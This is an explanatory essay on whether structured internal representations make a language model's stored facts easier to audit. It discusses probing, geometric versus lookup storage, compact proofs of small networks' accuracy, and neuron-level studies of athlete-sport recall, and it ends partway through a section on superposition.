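# Why structured internal representations would make model knowledge easier to audit

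## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that learns many facts while being trained to predict text. For example, it can answer that the capital of France is Paris. That fact is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but nobody can look up "France" in the weights as they could in a database. Auditing a model's knowledge means establishing what it has stored, how it will answer questions nobody has tested, and whether those answers are right.

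The work an audit takes may depend on how the model stores its facts. A network can store each fact as a separate entry in a lookup table, with no rule linking the entries. It can also store a shared structure, such as a map, from which many answers follow. According to one line of argument in AI research, structured knowledge is easier to audit because it generalizes predictably and an auditor can verify it as a whole, while memorized entries have to be checked one at a time. Different researchers defend different parts of this argument, and some also warn about the drawbacks of structure.

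### Where a transformer might keep a fact

The simplest kind of fact links two entities by a relation, as in (Paris, capital of, France). Most current language models are transformers, which first turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. The MLP layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, typically sets negative results to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the vector.

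Many researchers think factual knowledge is stored in the MLP layers. On this view, a layer works as a key-value memory, in which an incoming vector that matches a stored key ("France, capital") triggers the matching value ("Paris"). In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a different arrangement, in which an entity's embedding already contains its answers as a sum of vectors, one for each relation, and a small MLP only selects the part relevant to the question. If the facts are in the embeddings, an auditor who searches the MLP layer will find a selection rule and no facts. Ravfogel and colleagues add that in real models the structure might form at intermediate layers, particularly for names that span several tokens, so it is not obvious in advance where to look.

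### A hundred towns, stored two ways

Suppose a country has a hundred towns, no two at the same latitude, and a model answers only questions about which of two towns is farther north. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of towns, so there are 4,950 answers.

In associative storage each answer is its own entry. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, give the simplest version as a formula. With the letters slightly changed, the score of a pair is

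$$\text{score}(u,v) = E(u)^T\, W\, E(v)$$

where $E(u)$ is the code for town $u$ and $W$ is a matrix of weights. The codes are arbitrary. They can be random vectors of length one, with enough coordinates that any two are nearly perpendicular, so that $E(u)^T E(v)$ is close to 0 for two different towns and equals 1 for a town with itself. All the facts are in $W$, which is a sum of one term $E(u)E(v)^T$ for every stored pair.

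This works as a lookup. When $W$ stores the pair $(u,v)$ for every $u$ farther north than $v$, and we ask about two towns $a$ and $b$, each term in $W$ contributes $E(a)^T E(u)$ times $E(v)^T E(b)$ to the score. That product is close to zero unless $u$ is $a$ and $v$ is $b$. So the score is near 1 if $W$ stores the pair $(a,b)$ and near 0 if not, with a little noise because the codes are only nearly perpendicular. The codes contain no geographic information, so if we shuffled them among the towns and rebuilt $W$ to match, the model would give the same answers.

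Geometric storage has no such table:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = G(u)^T\, G(v)$$

Here the facts are stored in the positions $G$. For the towns, let $G(u)$ be an arrow of length one pointing from the center of the Earth to town $u$. The dot product of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for neighboring towns and falls as the distance grows. Even if the training data contains only pairs of neighbors, a model that has learned the right positions will give a sensible score for two towns at opposite ends of the country. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' definition requires the score to reflect some notion of closeness over several steps, including for entities that never appeared together in training.

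"Farther north" needs a slightly different way of reading the positions, since the product above comes out the same whichever town comes first. Write each town as $G(u) = (x_u, 1)$, where $x_u$ is its latitude. Then

$$x_u - x_v = G(u)^T J\, G(v), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a positive result means that $u$ is farther north. There is a matrix in the middle again, which may look like a return to associative storage. But $J$ consists of four fixed numbers, the same for a hundred towns or a million, and contains nothing about any particular town. What separates the two kinds of storage is where the facts about individual towns are. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, use a formula of the same shape for family relations, with one matrix for "husband", another for "mother"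 and so on. A structured representation is any internal code of this sort, geometric or relational, in which one set of quantities serves many facts.

Shimojima uses the term "free ride" for an effect found in diagrams. Aarhus University's *New journal article by Jessica Carter* explains it as a property of some representations that lets a reader see a further consequence without extra work once certain information is in them. For example, a map of a hundred towns also shows the relative positions of all 4,950 pairs of towns.

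The map also rules out inconsistent answers. A table of 4,950 independent entries can hold any of $2^{4950}$ combinations of answers, including impossible ones in which A is north of B, B is north of C and C is north of A. A hundred latitudes can produce only about $2^{525}$ combinations, one for each way to put a hundred towns in order. A model that really answers by comparing latitudes can have the order wrong, but its answers will always be consistent with each other.

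If we also record the towns' mayors, we need at least a hundred entries for them, however we arrange the towns. This is because the name of one town's mayor doesn't help us predict the name of the next.

### The argument in steps

1. If a model derives many answers from one shared structure by a fixed rule, the structure and the rule together settle all of those answers, including the ones that nobody has tested.
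2. An auditor who has checked the structure and the rule has therefore covered all of those answers too.
3. Unrelated entries settle nothing about one another, so a correct answer on a tested entry is no reason to trust an untested one.
4. Hence, where a subject has a structure and the model uses it, structured storage makes the model's knowledge easier to audit than separate storage would.

Structure reduces the number of checks needed for the towns from 4,950 to 100, plus a check of the comparison rule, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for the mayors.

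Noroozizadeh and colleagues support the first step by describing a form of memory that lets a model infer relationships absent from its training data. The closest support for the second comes from researchers who use their understanding of small networks' internals to prove bounds on the networks' accuracy. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the computations inside models, supports the third by arguing that a pure lookup can be explained only by writing out its table. Each group could accept its own step without accepting the conclusion.

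The first two steps need a qualification, because Noroozizadeh and colleagues list retrieval from associative memory as precise and retrieval from geometric memory as approximate. Suppose an auditor finds that each of the hundred latitudes is correct to within a tenth of a degree. Errors of that size cannot swap the order of two towns whose latitudes are more than two tenths of a degree (about 22 kilometers) apart. They could swap closer pairs, so the auditor has to test those separately or measure the latitudes more finely. The hundred checks therefore cover the 4,950 answers except those about the closer pairs, which the auditor can identify.

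The third step holds for individual entries but not for the overall error rate. An auditor who draws 100 of the lookup table's 4,950 pairs at random and finds no error can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 percent. This takes no more questions than there are latitudes. But nearly 150 answers could still be wrong, and the sample doesn't show which ones. Whether that is good enough depends on what the model is for; it may be acceptable in a quiz app but not in a medical dosing table.

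The two kinds of storage also differ in how they respond to a knowledge edit, a change to a trained model's weights meant to alter one fact or a few. Suppose a surveying error comes to light and the northernmost town turns out to be the southernmost. In a model that compares latitudes, correcting one number changes 99 answers. These are entailed facts, which must change to stay consistent with the edited fact. (A smaller correction changes one answer for each town between the old position and the new.) In the associative model, an edit of one pair changes one answer. Its locality, the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged, is excellent, but it also leaves 98 stale answers that contradict the corrected one. Kim and colleagues hold that the success of an edit depends on the geometry of the stored knowledge as well as on the editing method. Geometric storage also lets one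 mistyped latitude make 99 answers wrong, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that the interdependence of facts in such storage may limit editing.

### What is stored, and what a probe can show

In the argument, "checking the structure" combines three separate questions: what the model has stored, whether it uses what the auditor reads, and whether that content is true of the world. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science in *Use and usability*. They separate internal states that carry information from states that hold it in a usable format, and both from states that actually affect what the system does. An auditor needs both of the first two answers to predict how the model will respond to an untested question, and the third to know whether the response will be right.

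The usual way to test whether a model stores some information is with a probe, a simple function fitted to read that information from the model's internal activity. For the towns, an auditor would run each name through the model, record the vector of activity at some layer, and use eighty of the towns to find a weighted sum of the vector's entries that matches the true latitude. If the same weights also give the right latitudes for the other twenty, the activity at that layer contains the information.

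Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this with nearly 40,000 real places and the Llama-2 family of models. Their probe is the matrix $\hat{P}$ that solves

$$\hat{P} = \arg\min_{P}\; \lVert Y - AP \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert P \rVert^2$$

where $A$ has one row of model activity for each place, $Y$ holds the true latitudes and longitudes, and the term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small so that the probe does not simply memorize its examples. On places outside the fitting set, the probe accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in position in the largest model.

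Gurnee and Tegmark also explain how a result like this could mislead. A model might have no map at all, only a separate marker for each country that switches on for places in that country. A probe could give each marker weights equal to the latitude and longitude of the country's center. It would then put every place in the middle of its country, and a plot of the results would look like a decent map of the world. The geometry would come from the labels the researcher supplied, since the model represents only which country each place belongs to.

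To tell the two cases apart, the researchers left out whole countries when fitting the probe, then tested it on places in those countries. They measured the error as the share of places that the probe put closer to the target's true position than it put the target itself. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far better than chance. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others, but at the wrong spot. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must convert into ours, but they add that a hierarchy of markers that ignored national borders could still produce the same result.

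The same problem arises with properties less tangible than latitude. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested as detectors of whether a model represents a sentence as true. The probes did badly on negated sentences, even after training on the positive versions and on other negations. They had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. An auditor who relied on such a probe would detect a real feature of the model but mistake it for the model's representation of truth.

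### Whether the model uses it

Even a probe that reads the right information shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a model's activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already shown that a probe can reliably recover a linguistic property from a model that cannot use it for its task.

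To test whether a model uses the information it encodes, researchers find the direction in its activity that seems to encode a quantity, push the activity along that direction, and see whether the model's answers change. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports that pushing along a "birth year" direction shifts the year the model gives for a person, by an amount that depends on the size and sign of the push. Results vary between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could recover relations between broader and narrower concepts in all four models studied, but in many of the tests, editing the directions the probes found had only a weak effect on the predictions of one model, Qwen3 14B.

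The towns example depends on this point, since the reduction from 4,950 checks to 100 holds only if the model answers by comparing latitudes. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) ran almost the same test on real places in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*. They asked Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, for the latitudes of places, and with the best of ten wordings it was right to the whole degree 72 percent of the time. They then took places that the model had got right and asked it yes-or-no questions comparing them, such as whether Cairo's latitude is higher than Jerusalem's. With the best wording, it was right 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Pairs less than a degree apart could account for some of the errors, but probably not for many.

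A linear fit to the model's activity during the comparison questions still recovered the latitudes well, with an $R^2$ above 0.8 (1 would be perfect). But pushing the activity along the latitude direction did not change the answers much more often than pushing it in a random direction. The model did better on birth years, getting up to 76 percent of comparisons right, and pushing along the birth-year direction clearly changed its answers. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that models use such directions for numerical comparison, which their birth-year results support and their latitude results mostly don't. An auditor who read a hundred correct latitudes out of this model, and therefore approved its answers to the 4,950 possible comparisons between them, would have approved answers that were close to guesses.

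Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, studied similar failures in ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, small by the standards of late 2026. They asked each model for numbers, such as the lengths of rivers, and also asked it which of two rivers was longer. The ranking implied by a model's own numbers was right more often than its direct comparisons. Of the shortcuts they identified, the strongest was relying on the order in which the question named the two items. The smallest Qwen3 model in the study was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Models also tended to choose better-known entities.

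Lehmann and colleagues also found that the largest models relied on their numbers more when those numbers were accurate, and that asking a model of any size to reason in writing before it answered made its comparisons match its own figures more closely. These findings partly support the argument, because they show that a model can come to use the structure it has. But the rule for reading the structure can change with the size of the model and even with the wording of the request, so the auditor has to check the rule under the conditions in which people will use the model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reach a compatible view in *World Modeling in Transformers*, where they argue from a model trained on taxi routes that a faithful internal map can coexist with unreliable navigation.

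### Whether it is true

Even if the model stores a position for every town and answers by comparing those positions, all its answers may be wrong. Suppose every text in its training data swapped north and south. The model would store each latitude with its sign reversed. The structure would still be regular, but the model would answer all 4,950 questions incorrectly.

A probe fitted to the true latitudes would not catch this reversal, because the fit would use a negative weight in place of a positive one and still produce an excellent map. The reversed numbers carry as much information about the towns as the correct ones. Baker and colleagues make the general point with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer's visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but the wearer reaches to the left for a cup on the right. The information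 alone doesn't show that either system is mistaken, so one has to look at how each system uses it.

So someone still has to compare the model with an atlas, but structure reduces the number of comparisons, from 4,950 pairs to a hundred latitudes. It also guarantees consistency, which is easy to overrate because a consistent map of the wrong country would pass every internal test.

### "Cannot be verified" is too strong

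Memorized knowledge can be verified when it forms a finite list. A short program can put all 4,950 questions to a model and compare the answers with an atlas, so an auditor can check every pair without any theory of how the model works. Explicit lists are in some ways the most convenient form of knowledge to audit. *GraphMERT* (2025) recommends knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and the relations between them, for sensitive fields because people can inspect and update each fact directly. It contrasts them with language models, whose facts are implicit in the weights and hard to trace.

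An auditor can reach a list inside a model only by asking the model questions, and the answers depend on the wording. When El-Shangiti and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B their latitude questions in ten wordings, the share of correct answers ranged from 48 to 72 percent. A single pass through the list therefore tests it under only one wording, and a careful auditor would need several passes.

The larger obstacle is the number of checks, which grows quickly. With a million towns, there are about 500 billion pairs to ask about, but only a million latitudes to check. The million mayors would need a million checks however the model stored them, and much of what people ask language models about, such as who wrote a given book or where somebody was born, is more like the mayors than the latitudes.

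## Proving the accuracy of a network that finds the largest number

The second step of the argument is that an auditor who has checked a structure and the rule for reading it has covered every answer that follows from them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this mathematically on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. They tried to prove that a given network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs, using far fewer steps than running the network on every input would take. To shorten the proofs, they used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out a network's algorithm from its weights.

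Each input consists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network has one attention head, no MLP layer and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average they got 99.92 percent of all possible inputs right.

### How the network finds the maximum

The network gives its answer at the last of the four positions. The attention head there assigns a score to each position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at the four positions. If we leave out some small effects of the order of the numbers, the network's score for a candidate answer $c$ is

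$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\, V(t_i, c) + D(t_4, c), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{A(t_4,\, t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{A(t_4,\, t_j)}}$$

where $t_1$ to $t_4$ are the input numbers. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer. The table $A$, known as the QK (query-key) circuit, determines which number the head attends to. The table $V$, the OV (output-value) circuit, determines what the head copies to the output. $D$ is a direct path from the last number to the output, and it contributes little.

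In the trained networks, $A(t_4, t)$ hardly depends on $t_4$, and it rises by about 1.24 whenever $t$ rises by one. The head therefore gives 42 about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much weight as it would give 41. For the input 17, 5, 42, 30, it gives 42 nearly three million times as much weight as 30, the second-largest number. $V$ then adds more to the score of 42 than to that of any other candidate, so the network outputs 42. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one input in 8,000.

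This resembles the model that compares towns by latitude. $A$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but almost all their variation comes from each number's position on a single scale. The largest component of $A$ is about 620 times the size of the next.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

Each proof combines a computation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The proof's length is roughly the number of steps in the computation. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, the guarantee will be weak but still true, whereas conclusions drawn from a probe could be false.

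The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is brute force, which means running it on all 16.8 million inputs and counting the right answers. This requires no understanding of the network, and there may be no shorter proof for a pure lookup table.

The next proof, which the researchers call cubic, uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. In the input 17, 5, 42, 30, the numbers 17 and 5 can both pull the average away from 42, but together they can't do more harm than two copies of whichever is worse. So if the network is right on 17, 17, 42, 30 and on 5, 5, 42, 30, it must also be right on 17, 5, 42, 30. (The proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers.) The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most $64^3$, or 262,144, ways to choose those three.

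Sub-cubic proofs avoid going through even these combinations. They find the worst case for each part of the network separately and then add the worst cases together.

In the table below, $v$ is the number of possible values (64), $k$ is how many numbers each input contains (4), and $d$ is the length of the network's internal vectors (32). The formulas omit constant factors, so the researchers' estimates of the actual number of arithmetic operations are higher. The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks.

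| Proof | Cost formula | Value of the formula | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{k+1}kd$ | 137 billion | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $v^3k^2$ | 4.2 million | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | 197,000 | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest checks of $A$ and $D$ | $v^2k^2 + vd + v^2d$ | 199,000 | 2.1 million | 28.3% |

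The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage grows with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which is too many to carry out. The cubic proof still guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent, and it ran in under two minutes. This strongly supports the second step of the argument, at least for a task this simple.

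As in the example of the towns, a random sample would be enough to estimate the overall accuracy, but the proof adds certainty about particular inputs. It counts correct answers group by group, so the auditor knows which groups the network is certain to get right.

Proofs that take fewer steps than the cubic one give much weaker guarantees, partly because they add up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, so a proof that adds them has to allow for −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums, which raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent. They also found ways to check $A$ and $D$ in fewer steps, as in the last row of the table,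 but these hardly changed the total number of steps. Checking $V$ still takes $v^2d$ steps, and they found no shorter way to check it.

### Errors with no pattern

No trained network follows its algorithm exactly, so a proof also has to cover the deviations from it. $A$ is the product of four smaller matrices. When Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each, what remained looked like random noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, before the network divides the scores by $\sqrt{32}$. On the same scale, raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score, so the noise has little effect.

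The obvious way to find the figure of 1.85 is to multiply the four noise matrices together, but the shorter proofs have to avoid that step. Multiplying the sizes of the four matrices takes less computation, but the result has to allow for the errors in all four lining up in the worst way. One measure of size gives a noise bound of 43, enough to make a number look six steps larger than it is. Another measure, which is faster to compute, gives a bound of 2,732. The whole range from 0 to 63 spans only about 440, so a proof that uses the larger bound can't guarantee any accuracy.

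The researchers lowered the bound to 5.7 with better methods that still multiply some of the matrices. A faster version that multiplies none gave a bound of 97, and switching to it cut this network's guaranteed accuracy from 64 to 29 percent. The researchers call such deviations structureless errors and think the way these errors compound is a key obstacle to short proofs.

This limits the argument even where the structure is clean. The networks are right 99.92 percent of the time, and their attention scores lie almost perfectly on one scale, but the shorter proofs guarantee an accuracy of 70 percent or less. Cleaner structure does help, since among proofs of the same type, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks whose scores lay closer to a single scale. But knowing the rule isn't enough, because the auditor also has to show that small departures from it never add up to a wrong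 answer. This was easy for the towns, since an auditor could measure the error in each latitude directly. In a network, the relevant quantities result from many successive multiplications, each with its own errors. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why these errors fail to compound. If they are right, even a perfect understanding of a network's algorithm may not lead to a short proof.

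### Addition on a circle

The network that finds the maximum has no MLP layer, which is where many researchers think language models store facts. Similar work on networks with an MLP layer has mostly used addition modulo a fixed number, which works like adding hours on a clock.

Networks that learn such sums often show grokking, meaning they answer their training examples perfectly long before they can answer new ones. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer first memorizes its training examples, then gradually builds a circular code that works for every sum, and finally loses the memorized part. An auditor who tested only the training examples could not tell these stages apart.

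On a 12-hour clock, the circular code would work out 9 + 5 as follows:

1. The network represents each number as a point on a circle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150.
2. It combines the two points into a single angle, their sum. 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees after a full turn.
3. It scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the gap between the candidate's angle and this one. The number 2 is at 60 degrees and scores 1, the highest possible. Its neighbor 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

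In general, the score of a candidate $c$ for the sum $a + b$ modulo $p$ is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

where $k$ sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. With a larger modulus, one circle isn't enough. If $p$ is 59 and $k$ is 1, neighboring numbers are only 6 degrees apart, and the right answer beats its neighbor by 1 to 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles at once. One network that adds modulo 59 uses $k$ = 12, 18, 21 and 22. If the four circles count equally, the right answer scores 4 and its neighbor about −1.4.

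*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied that network and 150 others like it. As a shortcut for the second step, these networks average the two points. The average of points at 270 and 150 degrees lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and the MLP layer then doubles that angle to 420. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling only by brute force, running every possible input through the layer.

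Yip and colleagues worked out how the layer does it. Each neuron responds most strongly to one angle and pushes the output toward twice that angle. Adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, where each neuron supplies one rectangle. With $\theta = 2\pi k(a+b)/p$ and $\gamma = 2\pi kc/p$, the exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\theta-\gamma)$$

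where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The right-hand side is the score from the third step, up to a constant.

This let the researchers bound the layer's error on all 3,481 sums from the positions and widths of the rectangles, without running any of the sums. In their main network, the bound was between 48 and 70 percent of the size of the correct output, depending on the circle. The actual error was 3 to 5 percent. A bound below 100 percent shows that the explanation captures something real, but this bound is more than ten times the true error. The rectangles are unevenly spaced, and the errors from gaps and overlaps partly cancel, but the researchers found no computationally efficient way to prove how much they cancel. The bound also covers only the MLP layer's approximation of the area, so it does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

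### One check for every pair

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, in which every combination can be undone. Addition on a clock is one example. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five cards, combined by doing one reordering after another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the circular code as a special case of a general method for groups that uses matrices in place of angles. Other researchers later proposed a different explanation of the same kind of network.

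In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not derive a useful guarantee from either explanation. Both explanations described real patterns in individual neurons but did not specify enough about how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues then found further structure that connected the two explanations and made a proof possible.

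The proof starts from an idealized version of the network. In the clock example, the score depends only on $a + b - c$, so a network that follows the rule exactly and gets 0 + 0 right must get every other sum right. The idealized card network has the same kind of symmetry, so a single run checks all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. The proof then compares the ideal network with the real one. If the right answer's lead in the ideal network is larger than the most the two networks' scores can differ, the right answer must also score highest in the real network.

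With $m$ neurons and a group of size $|G|$, brute force takes on the order of $m|G|^3$ steps, while this proof takes on the order of $m|G|^2$. In practice, brute force took 2.20 seconds and the proof took 0.75. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the card group, and their true accuracy averaged 100 percent. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for about half.

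Many of the networks that failed did not match the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. So networks that gave practically the same answers differed in whether anyone could verify them from the inside. The researchers therefore recommend such proofs for finding gaps in an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. But Wu and colleagues caution that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may allow for worse cases than necessary.

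### A weaker standard than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported Gross and colleagues' project, is looking for a substitute for proof because it considers proof too strict a standard to be feasible for neural networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the goal as combining interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of verbal ones. The substitute, called a heuristic explanation, can treat quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise.

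A hundred errors of size one, each equally likely to be positive or negative, could add up to 100, and a proof has to allow for that. But if the errors are independent, the total is typically around 10.

When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four noise matrices in the network that finds the largest number with random numbers of similar size, the largest effect on a difference between attention scores was about 1.3. This estimate is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than the upper bound of 5.7 that they could prove. But it is about four standard deviations too low, which suggests that the noise had some pattern. An auditor who relied on the estimate would have understated the error without any warning.

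There is also no settled standard for what makes a heuristic estimate good. ARC examined and rejected one way to formalize the idea that an estimate's errors should be unpredictable.

Researchers have made more progress on calculation than on proof. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method tracks the mean, the spread and other statistics of the neurons' activity from one layer to the next. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it was more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The lack of pattern that makes proofs difficult helps here, because unrelated errors tend to cancel. But these networks had random weights and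 had learned nothing, so the result is only indirect evidence about networks that store knowledge.

### How large a network these methods can handle

A person has to write a new proof for each kind of network and task, which makes the approach hard to scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of a model with one shared list of features. The bound on the error grows from layer to layer:

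$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. If every $K_l$ were 2, an early error could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers. The researchers tried the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained usable bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

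Other recent work proves narrower results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification software to find circuits with provable guarantees over ranges of inputs, but such software cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a single input to a bounded neighborhood around it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks for modular addition become perfectly accurate as their width approaches infinity, but the proof does not cover any trained network.

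Guarantees for whole networks on all inputs therefore seem to be limited to small networks that do one mathematical task. Llama 3 8B, the model that had learned latitudes but couldn't compare them, has about a million times as many weights as the network that finds the maximum. Full understanding is a stricter standard, and it has been limited to even smaller networks. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

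These networks differ from a language model in more than size. All the tasks here have a formula for the right answer, so a proof can compare the network's output with the formula. No formula gives the capital of France or the latitude of a town, so a proof about such facts would have to include an atlas, and it could only guarantee that the model's answers match it.

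## Athletes and their sports, a lookup table that resisted explanation

No formula gives an athlete's sport, and the athlete's name is usually little help. In December 2023, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, an attempt to explain neuron by neuron how a language model looks up such facts. Nanda had earlier worked out how a small transformer learns to add on a circle. The researchers found the part of the model that does the lookup, but they gave up on explaining how it does so after six or seven months of full-time work. They argued that such a lookup may have no explanation shorter than the list of its answers.

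### From a name to a sport

The researchers studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, because it was the smallest that could name the sport of many athletes. Each prompt gave a golfer and the word "golf" as an example, then named another athlete and stopped just before the sport. From a longer list, the researchers kept 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and the model is right about all of them because they kept only those for whom it gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent.

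For Michael Jordan, the model gets from the name to the sport as follows:

1. Attention in the first two layers copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" and adds it to what is already there.
2. The MLP layers that follow turn this sum into a vector that contains the sport in an easily readable form. Most of this happens in five of them, layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0).
3. Several attention heads, chiefly one in layer 16, copy the sport from the position of "Jordan" to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

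To test this account, the researchers removed everything it did not include. They first replaced the third step with a linear projection, which computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each sport, and picked the sport with the highest sum. They took the weights from the model instead of fitting them to examples, and this gave the right sport for 98 percent of the athletes. They then deleted the rest of the prompt and switched off all attention from layer 2 onward. Accuracy was still 94 percent when they kept enough MLP layers, and 85 percent when they stopped at layer 6.

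For two-token names, they could even replace the first step with the sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname. The final simplified model consists of this sum, the five MLP layers and a linear readout. It was right 86 percent of the time on a filtered set of athletes, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among three sports. This narrows the search for the stored facts to five layers with about 50,000 neurons.

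### Why adding the names is not enough

A single neuron can't do this lookup just by adding up the parts of a name. Suppose a neuron is active when the total for a name exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and let "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan" contribute $m$, $j$, $t$ and $d$. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, so a basketball neuron should be active for both:

$$m + j > \theta, \quad t + d > \theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad (m + d) + (t + j) > 2\theta$$

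At least one of the two sums on the right must then exceed $\theta$, so the neuron will also be active for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, regardless of who they are.

A network could avoid this by giving each athlete a separate neuron. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\ \text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$, where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, is active only when both names are present. But this requires one neuron per athlete, and the researchers expected that Pythia 2.8B has stored more than 50,000 facts in total.

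Networks can save neurons through superposition, which means storing more features than they have neurons or dimensions. A feature is any property of the input, such as "plays baseball". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in small networks, including one that must compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network keeps only the two most important features if they are often active together, but it can store all five if each is rarely active, as arrows in a plane spread out like the points of a star.

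Neighboring arrows in such a star are 72 degrees apart. To recover the features, the network takes the dot product of the stored vector with each arrow. When one feature is active, its own arrow gives 1, the two neighbors give 0.31 and the other two give −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from each result and sets negative values to zero, only the right feature remains. But if two features that are not neighbors are active at once, each of their arrows gives 0.19, while the arrow between them gives 0.62. After the same subtraction, only the feature between them remains, even though it is not active.

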